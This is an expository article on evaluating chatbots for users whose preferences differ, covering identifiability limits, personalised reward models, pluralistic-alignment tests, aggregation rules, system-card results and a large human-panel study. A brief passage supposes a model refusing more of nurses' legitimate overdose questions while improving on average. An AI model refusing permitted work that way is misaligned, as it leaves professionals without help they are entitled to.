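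Their guarantees require a lot of data. Suppose that, for one question, the true quantities lie at least 0.1 from the thresholds at which the right response would change. Guaranteeing that response with 95% confidence takes about 61,000 single choices, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with the option to abstain. These are cautious upper limits, and 512 single choices and at most 64 of each other kind were enough in their simulations, though the differences between populations were large and the data matched the theory exactly. The theory also assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their lasting preference is taken into account. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a casual choice look like a firm preference.

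The linked choices can concern different prompts. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of choices, each pair made by one person, to predict how likely a person is to make both. They then apply it to the same comparison entered twice to estimate how much users differ. The estimate relies on an approximation that works best for small gaps. With two camps at *t* = 0.5, it gives a variance of 0.24, close to the true 0.25, but at *t* = 2 it gives 2.3 instead of 4.

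### How many repeats are enough

The number of repeated comparisons matters because platforms seldom have many from the same person. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many times each person must compare the same two models on the same task before the data can be used to rank the models by average benefit.

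One of their methods asks each person *d* times and counts the wins *W* for the first model. It estimates that person's reward gap as

$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k},$$

with *H*₀ = 0. For a person whose true gap is 2, the estimate averages 0.76 with one answer, 1.63 with five, 1.87 with ten and 1.98 with twenty. Any single person's estimate is still very noisy, but averaging over many people removes the noise. Averaging doesn't remove the systematic error, which only more repeats can reduce.

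That error shrinks exponentially as *d* grows, so the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit between two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. A simpler method estimates each person's gap by maximum likelihood, caps it at the largest possible value and averages the results, but the number of repeats it needs is at least proportional to 1/Δ². Another of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and uses a fixed number on average, although a few people must answer many times.

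This lets the evaluator recover the average, which can't be recovered from a single comparison per person, but the average doesn't show which groups exist.

### Rankings of three responses

A ranking of three responses also shows several choices made by the same person. Suppose half of users rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison splits 50/50, as it would if everyone chose at random. But in the full rankings, *b* always comes second, whereas random ranking would put it second a third of the time.

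*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that developers need feedback comparing three responses when users differ in ways nobody has recorded. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the general result that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the mix of annotator types, and that rankings of at least three are necessary.

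Rankings of three can separate two opposed camps, but they are not sufficient for every population. If there are six equally large camps, one for each possible order of *a*, *b* and *c*, every ranking appears equally often, exactly as if everyone ranked at random. In such cases, an evaluator would also need repeated answers or an assumption about how many camps there are.

### Separating annotators without names

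Researchers can sometimes recover separate preferences from ordinary pairwise choices if they make strong enough assumptions. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators who compared coffees at different temperatures. One liked coffee iced and the other liked it hot. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator wanted. The researchers then fitted a model that assumed two annotators, each following the Bradley-Terry formula with their own tastes. This model recovered each annotator's preferences without data on who had made each choice.

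A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose one annotator gives iced coffee a reward of 4, lukewarm coffee 3 and hot coffee 0. A second annotator has the reverse tastes, and the first makes 40% of the choices.

| Comparison | Iced-coffee drinker | Hot-coffee drinker | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced beats lukewarm | 73% | 5% | 32% |
| Hot beats lukewarm | 5% | 73% | 46% |
| Iced beats hot | 98% | 2% | 40% |

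Lukewarm coffee wins both of its pooled comparisons. If one person with a single reward scale had produced the first two rows, iced coffee would beat hot 36% of the time. The observed rate is 40%, and the difference is evidence of the second annotator.

The trace is small, and in this example it vanishes if the two annotators supply equal numbers of choices. The pooled figures then become 39%, 39% and 50%, which fit a single person who likes lukewarm coffee best. Even when there is a trace, it is evidence of a second annotator only if each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, as the evaluator assumes. One person who chooses in some other way could produce the same 40%.

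The result doesn't contradict the impossibility proofs, because the proofs allow for any mix of users, while Dumoulin and colleagues ruled out most mixes by assuming exactly two annotators. They call having to know the number of annotators an important drawback. In a larger test, they simulated one annotator who preferred short sentences and one who preferred long sentences. A language model trained on 32,768 of their pooled choices wrote many medium-length sentences, and the method that had worked in the coffee example failed to separate the two annotators.

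### When the developer knows each user's type

At the other extreme, a developer might collect an answer from every type of user on every comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that a modified form of DPO can then learn the policy that maximises average reward, using only the comparisons on which all types agree. This works because σ(*z*)/σ(−*z*) = *e*^*z*, so the odds of everyone choosing *a* rather than everyone choosing *b* equal *e* raised to the sum of their reward gaps. With the earlier gaps of 3 and −1, unanimous choices favour *a* by odds of *e*², or about 7.4 to 1. Halving the exponent gives the correct average gap of 1.

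But the two types agree on only 29% of comparisons in this example, so the method discards the other 71%. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, any DPO-style method that learns the right policy must discard every comparison on which any types disagree. To use all the data, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

### Reward models for individual users

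Personalised reward models extend this idea to individuals. There are several kinds, and all require data showing which choices came from the same person.

- A variational model uses a second network to turn a user's earlier choices into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. The distribution stays wide when the user has made few choices.
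- An in-context model receives the user's earlier choices as part of its input and infers their tastes without any further training.
- A low-rank model uses a few underlying tastes, as Lee and colleagues did, but estimates each user's weights on them from that user's own choices instead of from recorded traits such as age.

Because these models learn from a person's own choices, they can in principle capture tastes that don't follow any recorded trait. LoRe, a low-rank method, starts with a pretrained reward model that turns each response into a list of numbers called an embedding. It learns *K* directions, each a set of weights for the numbers in the embedding. A response's score along a direction is the weighted sum of those numbers, and each user's reward for the response is their own weighted average of its *K* scores.

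A successful model of this kind would give an evaluator a list of preferences to test. But a model may predict a user's choices well only because it has learned what nearly everyone likes.

### Splitting shared preferences from personal ones

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, introduce a method, RBD, that separates the two. The reward of response *y* to prompt *x* for user *u* is

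$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V (\bar w + \delta_u).$$

Here *e*(*x*, *y*) is the embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers in their experiments, and *V* holds the *K* directions. The weights *w̄* are the same for everyone, while δ*ᵤ* is the personal adjustment for user *u*. After fitting the model, the researchers set every δ*ᵤ* to zero and measure how much its accuracy falls on choices left out of training. If accuracy doesn't fall, the personal adjustments weren't improving the predictions.

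RBD also allows negative weights, which LoRe does not. RBD can therefore use a single direction for brevity, with a weight of 1 for a user who likes it and −1 for a user who dislikes it. LoRe needs a second direction to represent the user who dislikes it.

The data don't determine the individual directions. Doubling a direction and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does mixing the directions and adjusting the weights to match. An evaluator therefore can't label the first direction "humour" and the second "brevity". Eldagla and colleagues analyse only the combined shared direction, *Vw̄*, and each user's combined direction, *V*(*w̄* + δ*ᵤ*), which these changes don't affect.

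### Planted preferences and real ones

The researchers first checked that RBD could find personal preferences they had planted. They created 60 artificial users, each of whom liked some qualities and disliked others, and had them all judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. For 37% of the response pairs, one user preferred the first and another preferred the second. In one run, a single shared direction predicted 52% of unseen choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

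Even here, predicting users' choices was easier than identifying the users. For about half of them, the recovered direction was most similar to one planted for a different user.

The researchers then turned to two real datasets. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on prompts that involve values. Community Alignment, the five-country dataset from the previous section, comes from a study of 15,000 people. For the main experiments, they used 200 English-language participants from Community Alignment who made a median of 225 comparisons.

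On Community Alignment, RBD predicted about 67% of unseen choices, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model. The whole gain came from the shared direction, since removing every personal term changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On PRISM too, a user's own direction predicted their choices no better than another user's direction did.

In several checks on Community Alignment, personal terms again did not improve predictions. RBD normally penalises large personal terms, but removing the penalty did not make them more useful. They also didn't help for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. For 60 new users, the shared direction alone predicted 66.6% of choices. Adding a personal term lowered this to 65.4% when the term was learned from 5 of a user's comparisons, and to 66.1% when it was learned from 50.

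LoRe predicted fewer choices correctly than the pretrained model it started from. Its published results were higher, but Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the released code, which stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. Correcting the error reduced accuracy on unseen choices from about 98% to 59%, so high accuracy alone is poor evidence that a model has learned anyone's preferences.

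### The injected-signal control

A method can fail to find personal preferences because the data contains none or because the method can't detect them. To distinguish these cases, the researchers planted a preference in PRISM's own embeddings. They chose a direction, removed the existing difference along it between the two responses in each comparison, and added an artificial one. Half the users preferred the response further along this direction, and half preferred the other. Each user had 15 comparisons.

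| Data | One direction for everyone | Each user's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial users | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM, nothing added | 57% | 54% |
| PRISM, artificial preference added | 57% | 88% |

With the added preference, RBD's overall accuracy on unseen choices rose from 54% to 83%, and it assigned 99% of users to the correct camp. Fifteen comparisons per user are therefore enough to detect some personal preferences.

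However, the added preference was very strong, at half the typical length of the whole difference between two embeddings. A difference pointing in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a component along any one direction of about a sixty-fourth of its length. Embeddings aren't random, but the comparison suggests that a real preference could be much weaker than the added one. The only other strength reported was eight times greater, so the control doesn't show how weak a preference could be before RBD missed it. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker preferences, or ones that the embeddings represent differently, may still exist.

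### Naming a direction

If RBD finds a useful direction, the evaluator still has to work out what it means. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in one quality, such as confidence. They averaged the differences between the embeddings to get a direction for that quality, then measured its cosine with the shared direction from Community Alignment. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The shared direction resembled 7 of 11 qualities more than chance would explain, but the cosines were below 0.08.

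These small values are hard to interpret because a quality's direction depends on which model wrote the examples. When two models wrote examples from identical instructions, the resulting directions for the same quality had an average cosine of only 0.67. Random variation in the examples doesn't explain this, since two halves of one model's examples gave directions with a cosine of about 0.95. The cosine between the two models' directions was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, so an evaluator could conclude that users like repetition or dislike it, depending on which model wrote the examples.

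The shared direction is less consistently recovered than its predictions. Fitting RBD separately to two halves of 941 Community Alignment users produced directions with a cosine similarity of 0.37. But their scores for unseen comparisons had a correlation of 0.92, and each half's direction was almost equally accurate on the other half's choices. An evaluator can therefore trust such a model's predictions more than an interpretation of its direction.

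"Shared" here also refers only to the participants in one dataset. The direction learned from PRISM predicted 60% of choices in Community Alignment, while the pretrained reward model predicted 64%.

### Why the personal terms did not help

One explanation is that the participants had no lasting personal preferences for these responses beyond the ones they shared. The shared direction fails to predict about a third of choices, but those choices could be momentary judgments that the same person would reverse the next day. The experiments cannot confirm this because they didn't compare a person's repeated answers to the same question.

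A lack of data is a less convincing explanation, at least for strong preferences. RBD found the planted preference with 15 comparisons per user, but found nothing useful in Community Alignment with more than 200 per user. It could still have missed weak preferences, especially since it had to learn the underlying directions from only 200 people.

The candidate responses may also have been too alike. A user who prefers informal answers cannot show it by choosing between two formal ones. The two successful tests do not rule this out, because both supplied variety that the real data may have lacked. The artificial users judged responses written to be high or low in each quality, and the researchers left out pairs between which a user was nearly indifferent. In the PRISM control, the researchers themselves added the difference between responses. This explanation is therefore at least as plausible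 as the first.

Finally, RBD may use the wrong kind of model, because it gives each person the same direction for every topic. Aiyer and Shao give the example of someone who wants concise answers for some tasks and detailed ones for others. Unless the embeddings capture the interaction between task and level of detail, the two tastes would partly cancel out in a single direction.

A new round of data collection could help separate these explanations by asking people some questions twice, letting them abstain, and deliberately varying the responses.

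| Explanation | Agreement with oneself, compared with agreement between people | What should make personal terms useful |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting personal preferences | About the same | Nothing |
| Too few choices per user | Higher | More choices from each user |
| Responses too alike | About the same, with many abstentions | More varied responses |
| Wrong kind of model | Higher | Letting a user's tastes depend on the topic |

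Saravanan and colleagues propose collecting a single answer for most comparisons and repeated answers for a smaller subset. The results could show lasting differences between users that the model does not capture, but the evaluator would still have to decide which of those differences the model should respect.

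## Stating what the model must do, and for whom

The claim that a chatbot "works for diverse users" is untestable because it leaves open what the model should do when users disagree and whose preferences determine whether it passes. Those people are the reference population.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three behaviours a developer could require. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas a society treats as acceptable to discuss. Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a particular perspective on request. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a given population would give it.

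Wu and Bodhwani apply all three to the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their made-up figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

| Required behaviour | What the model should do | What the evaluator needs for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Present all three positions | A list of positions that people support or find defensible |
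| Steerable | When told to put access for people with limited mobility first, answer from that priority | Independent evidence of what the priority implies |
| Distributional | Choose the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | The share of people who hold each position |

### Covering the range of views

For the Overton test, let *H* be the set of positions collected from people and *M* the set of positions in the model's answer. Wu and Bodhwani use two measures:

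$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}.$$

An answer that gives only the two kinds of expansion has 67% coverage and 100% validity. An answer that lists all three positions and seven more that nobody holds has 100% coverage and 30% validity. The evaluator needs both measures because a model can raise its coverage by listing more positions. The evaluator also has to count paraphrases as one position, or a model could seem to offer more positions by repeating the same one.

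Every position on the list counts equally here, whatever its share of support, so leaving out the 20% position is as bad as leaving out the 50% one. The result depends on who drew up the list. The *Roadmap* limits it to "reasonable" answers, and people who disagree about car-free streets may also disagree about which positions are reasonable.

### Following a stated perspective

An instruction can change a model's answers a lot and still not make them match the views of the people it names. Suppose a survey finds that residents with limited mobility choose the three positions 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. Without instructions, the model chooses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. When told to answer as these residents would, it chooses them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. The shift toward the third position, keeping the cars, fits a stereotype of people who have trouble walking, but only 20%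 of these residents chose it.

Total variation distance measures the gap between two sets of shares. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, or the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two to match. Wu and Bodhwani's test compares the distance from the group's real answers before and after the instruction:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g).$$

*P*₀ is the model's behaviour without the instruction, *P*ᵍ in the second term is its behaviour with the instruction, and *P*ᴴ is the survey result for group *g*. In the example, the distance rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so Δ is −0.2. The instruction changed half of the model's answers and moved them further from those of the group named in the instruction.

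An instruction to put access first states a priority but names no group whose answers the model could match, so the evaluator needs another standard, such as judgments from people who hold that priority. Whether an instruction names a group or a priority, it should have much the same effect when reworded. On questions where the survey finds almost no difference between groups, naming a group should barely change the answers. A larger change probably comes from the model and not from a real difference between the groups.

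Matching answers don't always show that the model adopted the perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed the intended process. An evaluator who looked only at the decisions could not have told which organisation's values a model was applying.

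### Matching the shares of opinion

The distributional test needs survey data, and a common source is GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. The version used in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has 2,088 multiple-choice questions, each with results from about 14 countries on average. It has one set of human answer shares for each question in each country, or 28,763 sets in total.

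A model can omit an opinion entirely and still have a small total variation distance from the human answers. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, members of a subgroup choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the third answer. A model that predicted 60%, 30% and 10% would have the same distance and include all three answers. The KL divergence, KL(human ‖ model), separates the two models, as it is infinite for the first and about 0.03 for the second.

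Small errors can also distort the differences between countries. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another favour car-free streets, a model that predicts 50% for both is off by 10 points each time and erases the difference. A model that predicts 70% and 30% is equally far off but doubles the difference. Wu and Bodhwani cite work that measures these failures separately, as flattening and caricature.

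The evaluator also has to say how they obtained the model's shares, because the results can differ depending on whether they read the probabilities of the possible first tokens, sample many answers, or ask the model to state percentages.

### Why one pass doesn't imply another

A chatbot that lists all three positions and always declines to choose passes the Overton test. It fails the distributional test because it never chooses, and it fails the steerable test if it gives the same list to someone who asked for one perspective. A chatbot that picks one position per conversation, in the right proportions, passes the distributional test but fails the Overton test because each user sees only one position. Another chatbot might answer from whatever perspective a user requests and recommend broad expansion when the user requests none, which would pass only the steerable test.

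Serving individual users well is another separate goal. Suppose each user wants the answer they would give themselves. A model that matches the population exactly will agree with a randomly chosen user 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. A model that always gives the most popular answer will agree with 50% of users, but it will fail the distributional test badly.

Researchers disagree about how to classify personalisation, the last of these goals. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism, in which the model is steered to a single user's perspective. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting what one person wants doesn't show that a model represents disagreement among many people. Under either classification, a developer who has tested only personalisation has no result for users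 whose preferences the model doesn't know.

### Choosing the reference population

Wu and Bodhwani divide reference populations into three classes: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by social or demographic traits. One survey can provide both a national average and an average for people under 30, and a model may match one but not the other. Narrower groups are more informative only if they contain enough respondents.

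Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism and related subjects to see which combinations of behaviour and population researchers have tested. Only 29 specified both a behaviour and a reference population based on real people. Some of these covered several combinations, so there are 38 entries in total.

| Required behaviour | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
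| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The zeros partly reflect the review's search and its strict criteria. The zero for steering towards a whole population depends especially on how the reviewers classified each work, because an instruction to adopt a general perspective often names no population. The two Overton zeros look more like a real gap. Under these criteria, no work had tested whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup actually hold.

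Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark to fill this gap. Researchers would put the same contested question to several groups, collect positions from each, and record which positions each group considers relevant or defensible. If the question were about car-free streets, the results could show that shopkeepers and cyclists both accept exemptions for deliveries, while only shopkeepers defend current access. A model would get no credit for attributing a stereotypical view to shopkeepers if the shopkeepers in the sample didn't support it.

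### When errors cancel

A population's shares are the weighted average of its groups' shares, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In Wu and Bodhwani's earlier example, two groups of equal size prefer answer A at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model reverses these rates. The total variation distance is then 0 for the population but 0.6 for each group.

The measured error depends on the order of the calculation. Pooling the answers before comparing them gives 0, because the model's errors of −0.6 and +0.6 cancel. Comparing the answers within each group and then averaging the distances gives 0.6. An evaluator could honestly call either result the "average error", so readers need to know which one was calculated.

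Errors that cancel out are easier to overlook when one group is small. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and the model overstates that group's support for A by 60 points. The total error will be zero if the model also understates everyone else's support by just under 7 points. An evaluator who checked only the total and the large group would see no large error.

### Turning separate results into a verdict

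Reporting each group separately avoids this problem but leaves the developer with several numbers and usually one decision. Suppose two models have these satisfaction scores for three groups:

| Model | First group | Second group | Third group | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.4 |
| Even | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The uneven model has the higher average. When each group is weighted by its share of users, the average estimates how satisfied a randomly chosen user will be, which is a sensible measure for a widely used product. It also rises when any group benefits. But gains for well-served people can offset losses to others, and the result depends on the weights. Here, the even model has the higher average once the third group makes up more than 40% of users.

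If every group gets equal weight, the result depends on where the evaluator draws the boundaries between groups, so equal weighting is not neutral. If the evaluator splits the third group into two halves that both score 0.4, the uneven model's average falls to 0.65, below the even model's, even though nobody's experience has changed. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about systems that combine several perspectives, where splitting a perspective in two gives it more influence under equal weighting.

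Under the worst-group rule, the evaluator picks the even model. The rule prevents a developer from neglecting a small group, and max-min training applies the same idea during training. But the rule ignores every score except the lowest. The evaluator would still pick the even model over one scoring 0.95, 0.95 and 0.69, so two groups would lose a lot for the third to gain 0.01. The rule also becomes harsher as the evaluator adds groups, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually below the true lowest score. If a model serves ten groups equally well, with a true score of 0.7 and a standard error of 0.05 for each, the lowest measured score will average about 0.62.

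Both rules compare scores between groups, which makes sense only if a score of 0.7 means roughly the same for each group. A Pareto comparison needs neither weights nor a common scale, because it ranks one model above another only if the first is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. However, it often can't rank two models. It ranks neither the uneven nor the even model above the other, and a ranking becomes less likely as the number of groups grows. If each group were equally likely to favour either of two models, independently of the others, three groups would all favour the same model 25% of the time, and ten groups 0.2% of the time. The Pareto rule is most useful for rejecting a model that is worse for everyone.

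The remaining option is to publish the separate scores and declare no overall winner. A hospital and a games company could then reasonably choose different models. Wu and Bodhwani argue that no averaging rule is universally correct and that the choice should follow from what the evaluator claims to measure. But a developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Without a stated rule, the developer can look at the results and then emphasise the numbers that favour release. Fixing any rule before the test removes this temptation.

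### Preferences that a model should not satisfy

A higher score isn't always better, though all of these rules assume it is. Suppose the third group is people with gambling problems who give high ratings to encouragement to gamble, like some of the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The uneven model might then have scored 0.4 because it refused to encourage them, and the worst-group rule would favour the model that did. Nor should a model fail because it dissatisfies users who want help harming someone else.

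Whoever decides which preferences to exclude has a lot of power. A developer could explain away any bad result by calling the affected group's wishes unreasonable. One safeguard is to keep measuring each excluded preference and publish its score, along with the reason for leaving it out of the verdict, so that outsiders can dispute the decision.

Whether to exclude a preference also depends on what the system is for. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. A model that estimates public opinion should report an ugly view at its true frequency, because leaving it out would make the estimate wrong. A tool for public deliberation may give neglected arguments more space than their support would justify. A system that gives advice need not act on a view just because some people hold it.

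### What recent system cards report

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises its safeguard tests by subject. The model did better than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. It gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests, mainly those about illegal substances, and was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. Child safety and mental health results were comparable. Neither model wins a Pareto comparison of these results. Anthropic calls the performance "broadly comparable", which is reasonable, but the phrase leaves unclear how much each subject counted.

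Testing for political even-handedness comes close to testing a model for different groups. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the aim as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. This is a different requirement from covering the range of views, and a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Among earlier models, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but 28% for acknowledging opposing viewpoints, while Llama 4 scored 66% and 31%. Language models graded the responses, so the scores don't measure whether people on either side would have found them fair.

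OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also divides most of its results on safety, robustness, health and factual errors by subject or type of request. OpenAI claims a Pareto improvement over its earlier models on two objectives, handling harmful requests safely and being helpful with legitimate ones. Because this claim compares objectives rather than users, some users could still be worse off. For example, Astra could refuse more of nurses' legitimate questions about overdoses and still improve on average if it refused fewer questions from everyone else. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. An average over all users would not show how this affects people flagged by mistake.

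The card's health results show how a combining rule can change the ranking of models. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. This adjustment lowered the earlier GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 58.7 to 57.0 and raised Astra's from 56.9 to 58.3, which put Astra ahead. OpenAI says it adjusts for length because long answers have more chances to meet the scoring criteria and can be less useful. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, the deduction is only 1.47 points, so brevity counts about half as much. Within each test, the rate is the same for all readers, including those who want more detail.

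OpenAI reports separate results for users it knows or predicts to be under 18. Its policies set stricter limits for them on topics such as sexual content, emotional reliance and eating disorders, and Astra followed these limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories tested. The results compare two models rather than teenagers with adults, and they measure compliance with OpenAI's own policy. A teenager who wanted romantic roleplay would count as well served when the model declined. That may well be right, but an evaluator would still have to ask teenagers which of the permitted answers they find useful, because these results don't show it.

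## Testing with human panels: coverage and cost

The most direct way to learn whether a chatbot suits a group of people is to recruit some of them, let them use it, and ask. HUMAINE is a large attempt to do this for many groups at once. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report 119,890 judgments from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who compared 28 chatbots. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to panels of paid research participants and would gain if developers decided they needed representative samples. They released the data, so others can check the analysis. Because the leading chatbots date from 2025, the study is now more useful for its method than for its ranking.

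### How people compared the chatbots

Petrova and colleagues recruited people from 22 groups in the US and UK. These were three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous chatbots side by side for at least three turns, with every message going to both. Separate conversations would soon have diverged, making the chatbots harder to compare. The drawback is that a follow-up question prompted by one chatbot's reply may make little sense in the other conversation.

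Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie on five dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, trust and safety, and an overall verdict. The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 people rated chatbots on 30 qualities. Many of those ratings were too closely correlated for the researchers to treat them as separate qualities.

TrueSkill, a rating system developed for matching video-game players, adaptively chose which two chatbots each person saw. It favoured pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict. Each of the 22 groups had its own tournament.

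### From choices to a ranking for each group

Twenty-eight chatbots make 378 possible pairs. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so on average a group compared each pair only five to seven times, far too few to calculate a separate win rate for every pair in every group. Petrova and colleagues instead fitted one hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model to all the data.

It starts from the Bradley-Terry formula, which has no place for ties. Davidson's extension adds one. If η is chatbot A's advantage over chatbot B for a particular participant, the probabilities are

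$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu.$$

The number ν measures how readily people declare a tie on a given dimension. Two equal chatbots tie 10% of the time when ν is 0.22 and 65% when it is 3.7. The table shows what happens when A has an advantage of 0.3.

| Readiness to declare a tie | A wins | Tie | B wins |
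|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 0.22 | 58% | 10% | 32% |
| ν = 3.7 | 23% | 64% | 13% |

Group differences enter through the advantage:

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_A - u_B).$$

Here θ is a chatbot's general skill, and *u* is the sum of its three adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing *u* by √3 keeps the sum on about the same scale as a single adjustment. Suppose A leads B by 0.1 in general skill, and the adjustments total 0.3 in A's favour for a younger participant and 0.4 in B's favour for an older one. A's advantage is then 0.27 for the younger participant and −0.13 for the older one. With ν at 0.22, the younger participant picks A 57% of the time and B 33%, while the older one picks A 39% of the time and B 51%.

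The statistical model is "hierarchical" because it assumes that the adjustments along one axis, such as age, come from a common bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates the width of that curve from the data. Through this method, called partial pooling, a group with few comparisons has adjustments near zero and a ranking close to everyone else's. With more data, the group can move further away. Before seeing any data, Petrova and colleagues expected a width of about 0.08. An adjustment of that size changes a chatbot's expected score against an equal opponent by only about 2 percentage points, so they started by assuming that groups mostly agree.

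Finally, the researchers average each chatbot's adjustments, weighting each group by its census share of the population. They divide the average by √3, as before, and add it to the chatbot's general skill. Suppose a chatbot's adjustments are +0.3 for people under 35, 0 for people aged 35 to 54 and −0.3 for people 55 and over. If these groups make up 28%, 32% and 40% of the population, the chatbot's skill falls by 0.02. If a leaderboard's voters were instead 80% under 35, 15% aged 35 to 54 and 5% older, the same calculation would add 0.13. The final score is the chatbot's expected number of points from one match against each of the other 27, with half a point for a tie.

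### What HUMAINE found

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Many models further down the ranking had scores too close to separate.

People's chatbot preferences differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues measured how far a chatbot's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

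Ranks exaggerate small differences when scores are close, and chance alone would move some chatbots by a place or two. But the groups were of similar size, so chance doesn't easily explain why age had about twice the effect of politics or ethnicity. Participants chose their own topics, which might explain it. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about sport, they may have preferred different chatbots because the tasks differed. Giving every age group the same prompts would show whether the age effect comes from topics or from differences in preference.

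On trust and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, against 10% for the overall verdict. Either the chatbots were about equally safe or the conversations rarely tested their safety. Petrova and colleagues recommend specially designed scenarios for such qualities. Ties also make testing more expensive. To collect 384 comparisons with a winner, an evaluator needs about 430 people for the overall verdict but about 1,100 for trust and safety.

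### The price of separate answers

The figure of 384 comes from the usual formula for estimating a proportion. To put a win rate within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, when the two chatbots are about equal, an evaluator needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

comparisons. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, and the median session took about 15 minutes, which makes £2.25 per comparison. Every person belongs to one age band, one ethnic group and one political group. Crossing these gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cells in the US and 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 in the UK, or 96 in total.

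| What the evaluator wants to estimate | Comparisons | Participants' pay |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of chatbots, everyone together | 384 | £864 |
| One pair, 22 separately recruited groups | 8,448 | £19,000 |
| One pair, 96 cells | 36,864 | £83,000 |
| All 378 pairs, 96 cells | 13.9 million | £31 million |

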